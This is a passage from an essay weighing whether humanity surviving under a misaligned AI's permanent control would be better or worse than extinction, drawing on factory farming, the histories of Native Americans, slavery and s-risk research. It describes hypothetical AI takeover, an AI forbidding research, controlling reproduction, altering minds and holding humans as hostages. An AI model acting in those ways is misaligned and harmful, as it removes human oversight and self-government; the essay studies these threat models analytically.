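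Williams gives the Corwin Amendment as an example of an attempt to make a wrong permanent. The United States Congress passed it in 1861, but it never took effect. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have preferred a disastrous war to a policy they could never reverse, because they might have been mistaken.

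### Factory farming without end

Factory farming shows what freezing a mistake could mean. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the misery of the tens of billions of animals farmed each year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Take 40 billion a year as an illustration. That is five animals for each person alive, or 500 over a century. Most are chickens, and a chicken raised for meat typically lives about six weeks. If all 500 lived that long, each century of human life would come with

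500 × 42 days = 21,000 days,

or about 58 years, of animal misery.

| How bad a day of an animal's misery is, compared with how good a human day is | Share of the reserve's value that farming cancels |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 6% |
| Equally bad | 58% |
| Twice as bad | 115%, so the reserve is worse than an empty Earth |

At the present rate, a reserve of a billion people would raise 5 × 10¹⁸ animals in a billion years. If the AI had prevented the people from changing the law, they might not be to blame, but the animals would suffer just as much.

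Custody need not have this result. People in the self-governing reserve could ban factory farming, and more easily than people can now. Williams notes that ending meat production in America would mean retraining half a million workers in meat processing alone, and that only a society able to absorb such costs can act on what it learns. An AI that provided for everyone could let people make the change without hardship. It could also end farming itself by supplying better food.

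It would make no difference to the animals whether people or the AI ended their mistreatment, but it could matter a great deal to whoever suffered from the next moral mistake. People who had never learned to correct themselves would depend on the AI to notice that mistake, and nobody would have much reason to trust a misaligned AI's moral judgment. The AI could also prevent anyone in the managed population from seeing the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that in the past even the victims of unjust arrangements often didn't recognise them as wrong.

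A free society might not correct its mistakes either. It could keep its farms and take them to other planets, or its values could get worse. Freezing today's values would prevent decline as well as improvement, which might appeal to someone who thinks morals are already decaying. But if Williams is right about the present, freezing those values would also preserve at least one atrocity.

### The case for a steady state

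Economists before John Stuart Mill mostly dreaded the end of growth. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill thought that this "stationary state" would be a considerable improvement on the England he knew. He disliked a life of "trampling, crushing, elbowing, and treading on each other's heels". The best condition, he wrote, is one in which nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer and nobody fears losing their place to someone more ambitious. He also wanted people to have solitude and wild nature, which endless population growth would destroy.

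The reserve could meet this description better than any country does now. But Mill was defending a steady population and stock of wealth, which he argued left as much room as ever for moral and social progress. He expected the art of living to improve faster once people were no longer preoccupied with getting ahead. He also hoped that people would choose to end growth before necessity forced them to, and he would have had little sympathy for a ruler that stopped them from learning.

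Scheffler's account of what people value comes closer to supporting a complete standstill. Knutzen observes that if we want the future mainly so that the things we love can last, each generation may as well keep the culture as it is. Many people would also say that progress is valuable only for what it brings. On that view, a society that already had health, leisure and good music would lose little if progress stopped.

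This is a good reply to Knutzen's regret about unfinished science, but a much weaker reply to Williams, because progress also ends wrongs that people haven't noticed yet. Contentment is poor evidence that no such wrongs exist, since the contented people are often not the ones who suffer from them.

### An AI that forbids only dangerous technology

An AI in control would not have to stop science, growth or moral progress completely. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence could aim to let things that already exist persist and grow, even if it could replace them with something better. Such an AI might allow all inquiry except work that could lead to dangerous inventions.

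Some of this restriction would be a benefit. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that is easy to make, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against. Free people would also need some way to avoid drawing one, and Bostrom warns that constant surveillance or censorship to prevent this could bring permanent stagnation or a repressive regime. A fair comparison is therefore between the AI's veto and the restrictions people would have needed anyway. Unlike those restrictions, the veto would also cover things that were dangerous only to the AI.

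Historians, mathematicians and astronomers could probably carry on much as before, so most of the value of discovery would survive if the AI also did not share its answers. People could still reform their schools, prisons and farms, but they would lose the ability to change themselves in more radical ways.

The veto could also do damage where it seemed harmless, because moral progress depends on science. Williams gives the example of fishing nets that kill dolphins. To end this practice, people would have to learn that killing self-aware beings is wrong, that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them and that there are other ways to get food. To find out whether machines can suffer, people would need to study minds and computers closely, and an AI worried about rivals would forbid that research. People might abolish factory farming and never learn that the AI's own machines were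 in pain, and if they did learn it, they could not make the AI stop.

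## What dependent and subjugated peoples show about such a life

Many peoples have survived conquest and lived on under rulers they could not remove. Those rulers were human, so we can't predict an AI's behaviour from theirs, but their subjects' experience is evidence about what such a life is like. This evidence is hard to interpret because most of these peoples suffered killing, poverty, forced labour and the loss of self-rule and of their way of life at about the same time. An AI that kept people healthy and fed would spare them some of these harms, so the most useful cases are those that help separate the effects of one harm from those of another.

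### Wards of the United States

In 1831 the Cherokee, who had a written constitution and a newspaper printed in their own script, asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on them. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that the Court could not hear the case because the Cherokee were not a foreign state. He called the Native American peoples "domestic dependent nations" and said their relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. A year later the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. But in 1838 soldiers still rounded up about 16,000 Cherokee for removal to the west, and perhaps a quarter of them died.

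Peoples who kept a reservation often came to depend on federal rations when they could no longer hunt. Several hundred Blackfeet starved in Montana in the winter of 1883–84 because too little food arrived. An 1893 law also let officials withhold rations from parents who kept their children out of government schools. An AI could feed people far more reliably than Congress did, but it would have the same power to control them by withholding food.

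A later case helps separate the effects of poverty from those of lost self-rule. In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee in North Carolina opened a casino and began sharing the profits among its members. Researchers who were already following local children found that behavioural problems fell by about 40% among those whose families the money lifted out of poverty. Anxiety and depression hardly changed. The Band already governed itself before the casino opened, so poverty itself had probably caused some of the harm.

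Outside control also seems to have done some of the harm. For much of the twentieth century, American presidents appointed the chief of the larger Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, sometimes for a single day so that he could sign a document. The Cherokee elected their own chief again in 1971, and from 1975 a federal law let tribes take over government programmes. The economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves studied 49 tribes with commercial forests and found that those using their own foresters instead of federal ones produced more and got better prices. During the 1990s, real income per person on reservations without casinos grew about twice as fast as in the country as a whole, though it remained well under half the national average.

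Tribal self-government still exists at the discretion of Congress. In the 1950s Congress ended its recognition of more than a hundred tribes, including the Menominee of Wisconsin, who soon had to close their hospital. The Menominee campaigned, and in 1973 Congress restored their status. People in the self-governing reserve would hold their local powers on similar terms, but without a vote in the body that could take those powers away.

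### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow of Montana were allies of the United States, and many of them survived the move to a reservation. Lear (2006), a philosopher, asks in *Radical Hope* what they lost. He starts with Plenty Coups, their last great chief, who said in the late 1920s that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

Lear does not read this as depression. A Crow man won honour in hunting and in the wars that protected the hunting grounds. His greatest deeds were "coups", such as planting a stick in front of the enemy and defending that spot to the death. On the reservation the tribes no longer fought each other, so nothing a man did with the stick could count as a coup, or even as a failed attempt at one. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, repeats Lear's comparison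 with ordering a buffalo burger. A customer can try to order one at a restaurant that has run out of buffalo, but in a world without restaurants nobody can order anything. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

Taylor thinks the loss was so complete because war was part of every area of Crow life, including children's names, women's dances and most prayers. If classical concerts disappeared from a modern city, a violinist would suffer badly but could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a campaigner. Most people in the reserve would be more like the violinist than the Crow. A few would have built their lives around influencing humanity's direction, and they could find that nothing they did counted as doing so any more.

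Lear bases much of his argument on a few words, and hunger could explain some of what Plenty Coups remembered. The economists Donn Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones compared peoples who had relied on the buffalo with peoples who had not. The buffalo peoples had been among the tallest in the world, and the generations born after the slaughter lost that advantage. By the early twentieth century their child mortality was 16 percentage points higher than among the other peoples, and their income per person is still about 25% lower. An AI could replace the food more easily than the purposes, because, as Taylor observes, outside help works only when it supports a project that the people have made their own.

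The Crow did find new purposes. As a boy Plenty Coups had a dream that warned of the end of the old life and advised his people to watch and learn from others, as the chickadee does. He persuaded them to take up farming, urged the young to go to university and led delegations to Washington that kept large territories for the Crow. The Los Angeles Times' *Discoveries* (2006) credits his vision with sparing the Crow many of the humiliations that other tribes suffered. Lear calls his attitude "radical hope", meaning hope for a good future that he did not yet have the concepts to describe. This recovery counts against treating "nothing happened" as a full account of Crow life. But it depended on the Crow being able to choose farming, education and politics for themselves, whereas in the managed population the AI would make such choices.

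### Youth suicide and self-government in British Columbia

Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, offer the best-known statistical evidence that self-rule protects people. They matched the suicides of indigenous people recorded by the coroner of British Columbia between 1987 and 1992 to 196 communities, known as bands. Among indigenous people aged 15 to 24, the suicide rate was 108.4 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province. Rates varied widely between bands, and 111 of them had no youth suicides.

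The two psychologists believed that young people are in most danger when they lose the sense of being the same person over time, and that a continuous culture helps them keep that sense. They looked for six signs that a band had preserved its culture or regained control of its affairs.

| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
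| Early efforts to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

The rate was 137.5 in bands with none of the markers and zero in bands with all six.

The low suicide rate in self-governing bands, 18.2 over five years, is based on only two deaths, because just 2,201 of the 17,902 young people lived in those bands. At the other bands' rate there would have been about 13. Chance would rarely produce such a gap if the deaths were independent, but suicides cluster, and five more in a single self-governing band would have raised the rate to about 64. Some of the paper's summary claims also go beyond its data. It says that rates in some communities were 800 times the national average, but the highest rate it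 reports for any band is about 250 times the rate for the whole province.

A follow-up covering 1993 to 2000 found a similar pattern. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde also found almost no correlation between poverty and suicide among the bands (0.11, not statistically significant). This is some evidence against poverty as the explanation, but nearly all the bands were poor, so the test could not show how prosperity would have affected suicide. They also found that no band had self-government without other markers, which makes its effect very hard to isolate.

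Critics disagree about what the markers measure. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, suggest that the markers may reflect administrative autonomy as well as culture. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* classes five of the six as signs of advocacy, protest and empowerment and only one as cultural. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some third factor may explain the link. For example, a united, well-run community is more likely both to win self-government and to look after its young people. This is difficult to check because Canada heavily restricts data on suicides in First Nations, according to *Is Suicide a Water Justice Issue?*

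Oster and colleagues knew of no attempt to repeat the work elsewhere, so they studied diabetes in 31 First Nations in Alberta. Communities where more people knew their traditional language had less diabetes, even after allowing for social and economic differences. The Cree and Blackfoot leaders they interviewed resented dependence on the government, but many added that self-rule was worth little unless rooted in their culture. Evidence from Australia also suggests that the loss of self-rule can't be the whole cause. *Factors Associated with Thoughts of Self-Harm or Suicide* reports that suicide among Aboriginal people was rare until about fifty years ago, long after colonists had taken most of their land and independence.

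All 196 bands lived under a Canadian state they had no power to remove, which may be the most important fact for judging custody. More than half still had no youth suicides. If self-rule did protect young people, control over schools, clinics and land was enough. The reserve would keep much of that control, while the managed population would have none.

### Slavery under a good master

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson compared 66 slaveholding societies and defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means that the slave has no recognised claim on parents, children or ancestors. A slave may love his daughter, but nobody has to respect the bond, and his master can sell her. Patterson calls this condition social death because the slave has no place in the community except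 through his master.

He also describes slavery as a substitute for actual death, usually death in war. The captor spared a prisoner's life on condition that the prisoner accepted complete powerlessness. Humans would be in much the same position if an AI that could have killed them kept them alive under its control.

Patterson's definition does not require hard labour or cruelty, and some slaves suffered neither. Ibrahim Pasha, a slave and close friend of the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, became grand vizier and one of the richest men in the empire, but Suleiman had him strangled in 1536. Harriet Jacobs, born into slavery in North Carolina, had a kind mistress who taught her to read. When the mistress died, she left Jacobs to a small child, whose father harassed Jacobs for years. An AI would not die and leave the people under its control to a worse heir, but its aims might change.

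In 1835 Frederick Douglass worked for William Freeland, who fed him properly and gave him reasonable hours. Douglass called Freeland the best master he ever had, but began planning his escape while working for him. A slave with a bad master wants a good one, he wrote, but "give him a good master, and he wishes to become his own master." Comfort seems to have strengthened his objection to being owned, and the same could happen to people in the reserve after a few comfortable generations.

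Some historians think Patterson's picture is too bleak. Vincent Brown argues that social death better describes what slaveholders tried to impose than how enslaved people lived. Enslaved people formed families, buried their dead with ceremony, worshipped and organised revolts. If they could build a shared life in those conditions, people in the reserve surely could, since nobody would be selling their children. Natal alienation is a greater danger in the managed population, where the AI would control reproduction and decide what children learned about their ancestors.

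For most enslaved people the worst harms were violence, forced work and the break-up of families, which all served to extract labour or money. Douglass's year with Freeland suggests that even when those harms are slight, slavery can be bad enough to make a person risk his life to escape it.

### Losing power without losing comfort

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that AI values would be worse than human ones, has suggested a gentler comparison with Europe's aristocrats during the industrial revolution. It weakened them as a class but did not necessarily make individual aristocrats worse off, and it left most other people better off. Humans might likewise lose relative power to AIs and still grow richer, living off their property much as retired people do.

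British peers fit this description well. In 1911 the House of Lords lost the power to permanently block most laws, and in 1999 most hereditary peers lost their seats. Many families had to sell land, but plenty stayed rich. Few people would call their lives wretched, so losing power over others evidently doesn't have to ruin a person's life.

But the peers kept a share of power. They could sue the government and hold office, and in 1963 the Earl of Home became prime minister, giving up his title a few days later. Those who lost their seats in 1999 gained the right to vote in general elections. People in custody could do nothing comparable. The AI would also control the law, so they could not count on the legal protection of property that Barnett expects humans to have in a world of more capable AIs. Aristocrats did much worse where the new rulers were hostile. After 1917 the Bolsheviks took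 the Russian nobility's estates, denied many nobles the vote, and killed or drove out large numbers of them.

The comparison fits the loss of the galaxies better than it fits life on Earth. Humanity's claim to billions of empty star systems is arguably a privilege, like a duke's claim to govern his county, and people could live well without it. No duke had to accept a ban on leaving home, which is a different kind of loss.

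States have left a few peoples almost entirely alone. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where an estimated 50 to 200 people live by hunting, fishing and gathering. The islanders drive visitors away with arrows. India could easily overrun the island, so by the definition in the first section its people are about as powerless as a population can be. Yet as far as anyone can tell, they rule themselves and their way of life is intact.

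Contact has often been far worse than this kind of isolation. More than half of the Nahua of Peru died, mostly from ordinary infections, after loggers first reached them in the 1980s. But the Sentinelese probably have little idea how powerful India is, whereas people in the reserve would know about the AI. India's policy also withholds modern medicine, which an AI could supply. Nobody has been able to ask the Sentinelese whether they are content.

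### A ruler with no use for its subjects

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also applies its point about farmed animals to conquered peoples. An AI that needed nothing from humans would lack the motive for most of the cruelty of slavery.

Americans treated the Cherokee brutally for a different reason. They mostly wanted Cherokee land and had little use for Cherokee labour, so the people living there were in the way. Humans could similarly be using matter and sunlight that an AI wanted. One commenter on the essay cites indigenous peoples as a reason to doubt that AIs trained on human behaviour would make room for others. Another replies that people spend some of their resources on preserving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive.

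Being useless to those in power also leaves people with less leverage. In the eighteenth century the French and British around the Great Lakes needed Native hunters for the fur trade and Native warriors against each other, so they had to bargain, give presents and respect local customs. After 1815 the United States had little need for either, and it soon turned from bargaining with Native peoples to removing them. Enslaved people could slow their work or run away, and their owners had a financial reason to keep them alive. A mature AI would not need human labor, so people under it would escape exploitation but lose this kind of leverage.

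The table sorts the historical harms by whether they would recur once custody was established, assuming that the AI keeps people healthy and fed.

| Harm | Clearest historical case | The reserve | The managed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Cherokee removal | Absent | Absent |
| Poverty | Buffalo peoples after the slaughter | Absent | Absent |
| Exploitation | Slavery | Absent | Absent |
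| Loss of local self-rule | Reservations under federal officials | Mostly avoided | Complete |
| Loss of meaning | The Crow | Serious for a few | The AI decides what seems meaningful |
| No say over the ruling power | Slavery, even under a good master | Complete | Complete, though few may mind |

The first three harms caused a very large part of the misery in these histories. A peaceful reserve without them would probably be a far better place to live than any reservation or plantation has been. It is hard to say how much better, because no historical population suffered the last three harms entirely without the first three.

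### Whether survivors prefer having survived

Most conquered peoples chose to live when they had a choice. Neither Plenty Coups nor Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, led his people in a fight to the last person. Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the American government as Plenty Coups did, but in 1881, with his followers starving in Canada, he returned to the United States and surrendered. Taylor judges that Plenty Coups was the more realistic of the two, while Lear declines to choose between them.

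Some people under slavery judged differently. Douglass wrote that he and his friends planned their escape even though they faced "almost certain death" if it failed. In 1856 Margaret Garner, who had escaped from Kentucky to Ohio with her children, killed her two-year-old daughter rather than let slave catchers take the girl back. We can't dismiss such choices, but they were responses to slavery, with its whippings and sales, and Douglass was risking his life for a real chance of freedom.

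Descendants' views are more one-sided, and it is very hard to find any who argue that their people should have died out instead. The United States census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900. In 2020, about 9.7 million people reported Native American or Alaska Native ancestry, though part of the increase comes from more people choosing to report it. Native American writers mourn what their ancestors lost and often celebrate having survived. The Anishinaabe author Gerald Vizenor uses the word "survivance" for an active presence that goes beyond endurance.

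Such gratitude is weak evidence, however, because hardly anyone regrets that their ancestors lived when they would not otherwise exist. Nobody is left to disagree from peoples who died out, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, whose last known member, Shanawdithit, died in 1829. Gratitude from a managed population would be even weaker evidence, because the AI could produce it at will. The choices of people who faced subjection themselves are more informative, and they suggest that life in the reserve would be well worth living for most of the people who had to live there.

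Those people also had reasons for hope that people in permanent custody might not have. The Cherokee and the Menominee regained their governments partly because the United States reversed the policies that had taken them away. The abolition of slavery depended on people who had never been slaves. Plenty Coups told his people that if they learned what the white man knew, he could never oppress them again. No conquered people has ever had proof that its subjection would last forever, so we can't learn from history how many would have chosen to go on living with that knowledge.

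## When survival under AI control would be worse than extinction

Survival under AI control would be worse than extinction if people's lives were, on balance, worse than no life at all. Most conquered peoples preferred subjection to death, but an AI could keep people in conditions that almost nobody would choose over death. Survival would also be worse than extinction if keeping people alive caused enough suffering elsewhere to outweigh the good in their lives.

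Earlier, *R* stood for the value of the survivors' lives, and whatever the AI built elsewhere cancelled out. Suppose now that sparing humans makes the rest of the AI's civilisation worse by an amount *D*. Then

custody − extinction = *R* − *D*,

and custody is the worse outcome whenever *D* is greater than *R*.

A life can be worse than none. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor admit that such answers are predictions. Many people who live with these conditions value their lives. Voluntary euthanasia is better evidence, because the people who choose it know what their lives are like. But it shows only that some individuals reach this point, and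 there is no clear precedent for a whole population that would be better off dead.

### S-risks

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes:

- Astronomical suffering: only a fraction of a population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction's suffering dwarfs all the suffering in Earth's history.
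- Net suffering: at some point in time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- Pan-generational net suffering: unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

If a happy life counts as +1 and an unhappy one as −1, only pan-generational net suffering is necessarily worse than extinction. In the other two cases, happy lives could make up for the unhappy ones.

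An s-risk therefore need not involve an outcome worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. An outcome can also be worse than extinction without involving an s-risk. If an AI tormented today's eight billion people for a century and then let them die, a quick death would have been far better for them. But their suffering might not exceed that of all the animals that have ever lived, let alone vastly exceed it.

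*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks arise when the efficient way to achieve some goal also causes suffering, as factory farming does now on a smaller scale. Agential s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on a great many planets, involve no powerful agent. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere.

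### The break-even chance

Suppose that custody could turn out well or terribly. Good custody is worth *g* more than extinction, terrible custody is *b* worse than extinction, and *q* is the chance of the terrible kind. Custody is better than extinction in expectation if

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *b* > 0,

which means

*q* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *b*).

If terrible custody is as bad as good custody is good, custody is a better bet than extinction as long as *q*, the probability that custody is terrible, is below 50%. If terrible custody is 100 times as bad as good custody is good, *q* must be below 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%.

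The limit also depends on how many people each kind of custody would hold and how long it would last. In the table, a year of torment is 100 times as bad as a good year is good.

| Terrible custody compared with good custody | *b* ÷ *g* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth as long, or a thousandth as many people | 0.1 | 91% |
| Same length, same number of people | 100 | 1% |
| Ten times as many people | 1,000 | 0.1% |
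| A thousand times as long, or a thousand times as many people | 100,000 | 0.001% |

The first row might apply if an AI tormented people for some temporary purpose, and the last row might apply if it could copy minds. Lengthening both kinds of custody by the same factor changes nothing as long as value is proportional to years of life.

A ceiling on the value of good lives would change the result. With the very low ceiling that made the self-governing reserve almost as good as anything humanity could achieve, the reserve's 10¹⁶ good lives are worth only about as much as the first 10¹². If suffering has no ceiling, 10¹⁶ lives of torment are as bad as 10¹⁸ good lives would be good without one. The break-even chance of torment is then about one in a million. A low ceiling is one of the best reasons to think custody is much better than extinction, but it also makes that judgement extremely sensitive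 to a small risk of torment.

For people who care only about their own lives, better medicine could increase the danger by prolonging torment. Someone who expects 40 good years in custody, but might instead spend 1,400 years in torment, should accept no more than about a 0.03% risk of that torment.

The same formula applies to a population in which some people live well and others suffer. If each year of torment cancels 100 good years, then when more than about 0.99% of the population is in torment, the population as a whole is worse off than if it had never existed.

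The figure of 100 is only an illustration. Sotala and Gloor report psychological research showing that bad experiences affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones, but that research doesn't give a ratio. They also say future technology may allow states of mind worse than anything a human brain can now experience, which could push the ratio far above 100.

### What an AI might want people for

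Humans feature in nearly everything an AI learns from, so it might come to want something specific from them. Greenblatt suggests in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that training could leave an AI with a distorted version of the goals its makers intended. A commenter lists odd goals an AI might have for the Earth, such as making everything as law-abiding as possible or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. The commenter expects an AI with such goals to kill everyone, but some versions would require living people. For example, an AI that loved being helpful might keep people permanently in need of help.

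Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely but not negligible. He expects that an AI reflecting on its goals would usually settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans who happen to be alive. Even if it didn't, he thinks the result would probably be much less bad than a universe designed to maximize suffering.

An AI could also alter people's minds without their consent. For a hedonist, being rewired into bliss is no worse than death, but the same technology could be used to hurt people. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* mentions the possibility of wiring reward and punishment directly into subjects' brains. Some of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover could be fates worse than death, because he includes people whom an AI alters in ways they would consider as bad as death or worse.

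People might also be valuable as hostages. If a rival AI or an alien civilisation cared about humans, the AI that held them could threaten to torture them unless its rival gave way. Althaus and Gloor think such extortion could occur when one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other isn't. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would harm one powerless group, but he expects threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. An AI would gain little by carrying out a threat that had already worked, so most of the suffering would come from threats that failed. Killing everyone wouldn't remove this danger, because the AI could create new minds to threaten, so only the additional suffering of real human hostages counts against survival under AI control.

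Neglect requires only a faint wish to keep people alive. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, and it might run the shelter badly. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do extremely low-priority things well, even when those things take few resources. Nesov argued that an AI could easily provide good living conditions, but it would still have to attend to them.

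A badly run shelter would probably not be worse than extinction, though. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of people living in slums, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One woman who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son, her marriage and her prayers. Sotala and Gloor caution that people can be satisfied with their lives and still suffer. But if conditions became much worse than in a slum, many people would die, and neglect would lead to extinction unless the AI worked to keep them alive.

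### Tyranny without end

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which is about human rulers, the economist Bryan Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He quotes the passage on Econlib (2008).

Caplan observes in an earlier Econlib post (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. An AI would never die and leave power to a milder successor. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that AI could therefore preserve an oppressive regime for millennia.

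AI control could be permanent without being cruel. Human tyrants use terror largely because they depend on their subjects, and an AI with its own robots would not depend on people. Permanent terror would require an AI that valued obedience for its own sake, or one that could hold power but still needed people.

Even a very cruel regime may not make the average life worse than no life. In the early 1950s the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, held about 2.5 million people, roughly 1.4% of the population. If a year in a camp was 100 times as bad as an ordinary Soviet year was good, the suffering in the camps outweighed the good in everyone else's lives, and the country was worse than an empty one. Few people would accept that, and many prisoners struggled to stay alive. A ratio of 100 therefore seems much too high for a labour camp, although it might be too low for torture by a superintelligence.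 If we simply add up the good and bad years, endless Stalinism would probably be better than extinction.

### Suffering outside the human population

Most of the suffering that people fear from a misaligned AI depends little on whether humans survive. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that builds vast numbers of worker minds and gives them the capacity for pain because pain is an efficient way to direct behaviour. An AI indifferent to suffering could do this whether or not it spared humanity. This suffering could be the worst thing that ever happened, but it would count equally against both outcomes, so it would not make survival under AI control worse than extinction.

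An AI might simulate more people if humans survived than if they went extinct. Baumann suggests that an AI might run many simulations to learn about human psychology or to predict behaviour. If the simulations were detailed enough, the simulated people could be conscious. An AI that had killed everyone would have less reason to run them than one shaping the beliefs of a managed population, which might test every change on simulated people first and then delete them. If a year of torment cancels 100 good years, ten million simulated people in torment at any given time would cancel the happiness of a billion real people.

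Wild animals could matter even more. Baumann points out that they make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth and suffer from hunger, injury, disease and predators. An AI that killed humanity by expanding its industry would probably destroy wildlife too, whereas one that kept the Earth habitable for people might preserve wildlife for a billion years. If most wild animals have bad lives, the reserve could therefore be worse than extinction even if everyone in it was happy. Preserving wildlife would instead be another reason to prefer custody if the animals' lives are mostly good. People disagree deeply about which is true. Either the AI or the people in the reserve might also eventually find ways to help the animals.

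### Why indifference would usually kill

Greenblatt thinks that if an AI had no motive to keep humans alive, its industry would kill them as a side effect. Tormenting them would take more effort, because the AI would have to feed them and stop them from killing themselves. It would also need some use for their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite a similar argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and tend to be cruel when cruelty is the easiest way to get what they want. Nesov argued that a mature AI would need nothing from humans, which would remove this reason for cruelty.

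Althaus and Gloor reply that there are many ways for things to go wrong and only one has to happen. If there were ten independent routes to terrible custody, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

However, the routes are probably not independent, and some may be far less than 0.5% likely. Althaus and Gloor also point out that evolution, which has no concern for suffering, produced an enormous amount of it in wild animals. This is a good reason to fear what an AI might do to the workers it creates, but a weaker reason to fear for humans, whom the AI would not need.

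The argument from indifference is also weaker when applied only to takeovers that people survive. Suppose that, out of 1,000 takeovers, indifferent AIs kill everyone in 700, mildly kind AIs keep people comfortably in 297, and AIs with some use for human misery keep people in torment in 3. Torment follows only 0.3% of takeovers but makes up 1% of the cases in which people survive, and the break-even formula uses the 1% figure as *q*. Any AI that keeps people has a reason to do so, which might be a bad one. Greenblatt thinks that some AIs might spare humanity because aliens or other AIs compensated them for it. Those offering the compensation would presumably insist on decent treatment, but their concern would also make it useful to threaten humans.

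Greenblatt guesses there is about an 8% chance that active motives to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, would cause many deaths after a takeover. If one in eight of these cases meant lasting torment, torment would follow 1% of takeovers, which is about the limit when *b* is 100 times *g*. But the one-in-eight figure is invented, and there is currently no data to replace it.

There is evidence that lives can be worse than death and that powerful agents sometimes inflict terrible suffering on those they control, but claims about which motives an AI would have, how long it would act on them and how intense the suffering would be rest on argument alone. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and thinks that s-risks nobody has imagined might be more important than all of them. If *b* is 100 times *g*, someone who puts *q* at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 5% would reach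 opposite conclusions, and both could defend their figures.

### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that consider preventing suffering more important than creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe four ideas behind such views, which affect the break-even chance in different ways:

| Idea | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Helping the worst off matters most | *b* rises, so the break-even chance falls |
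| Making existing people happy matters more than creating happy people | Later good lives add little or nothing to *g*, but later bad lives still add to *b* |
| No amount of happiness can make up for torture | *b* has no limit, so the break-even chance is practically zero |
| Happiness is only the absence of suffering | New lives add nothing to *g* |

Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness a person thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. They argue that preventing extinction is good only if the future's expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than this rate. Two people who agree completely about what an AI would do could therefore still disagree about whether they should want it to spare humanity.

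A violent extinction would still be harmful under all of these ideas. If an AI killed eight billion people painfully, the takeover itself would cause extreme suffering, some of it perhaps as bad as torture. Even someone who thinks no happiness could make up for torture would have to compare that suffering with the suffering that might follow if people survived.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, objects to the gamble itself. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent when the possible benefit would go to someone else. He thinks the same of imposing such a risk for a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't relieve anything bad. He compares two drivers who endanger pedestrians by speeding. The driver taking an injured person to hospital to save her from chronic pain seems justified, but the one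 who only wants to make someone's pleasure more intense does not.

Under AI control, the people who would suffer if things went terribly are mostly different from the people who would flourish if things went well, because different people would be born in each future. The happiness of people in one possible future can't compensate those who would be tormented in another. A critic could reply that this reasoning also counts against having children today, since any child might suffer terribly and none has agreed to the risk. Knutsson seems willing to accept much of this, and notes that not creating people is an exceptionally effective way to protect them from disaster.

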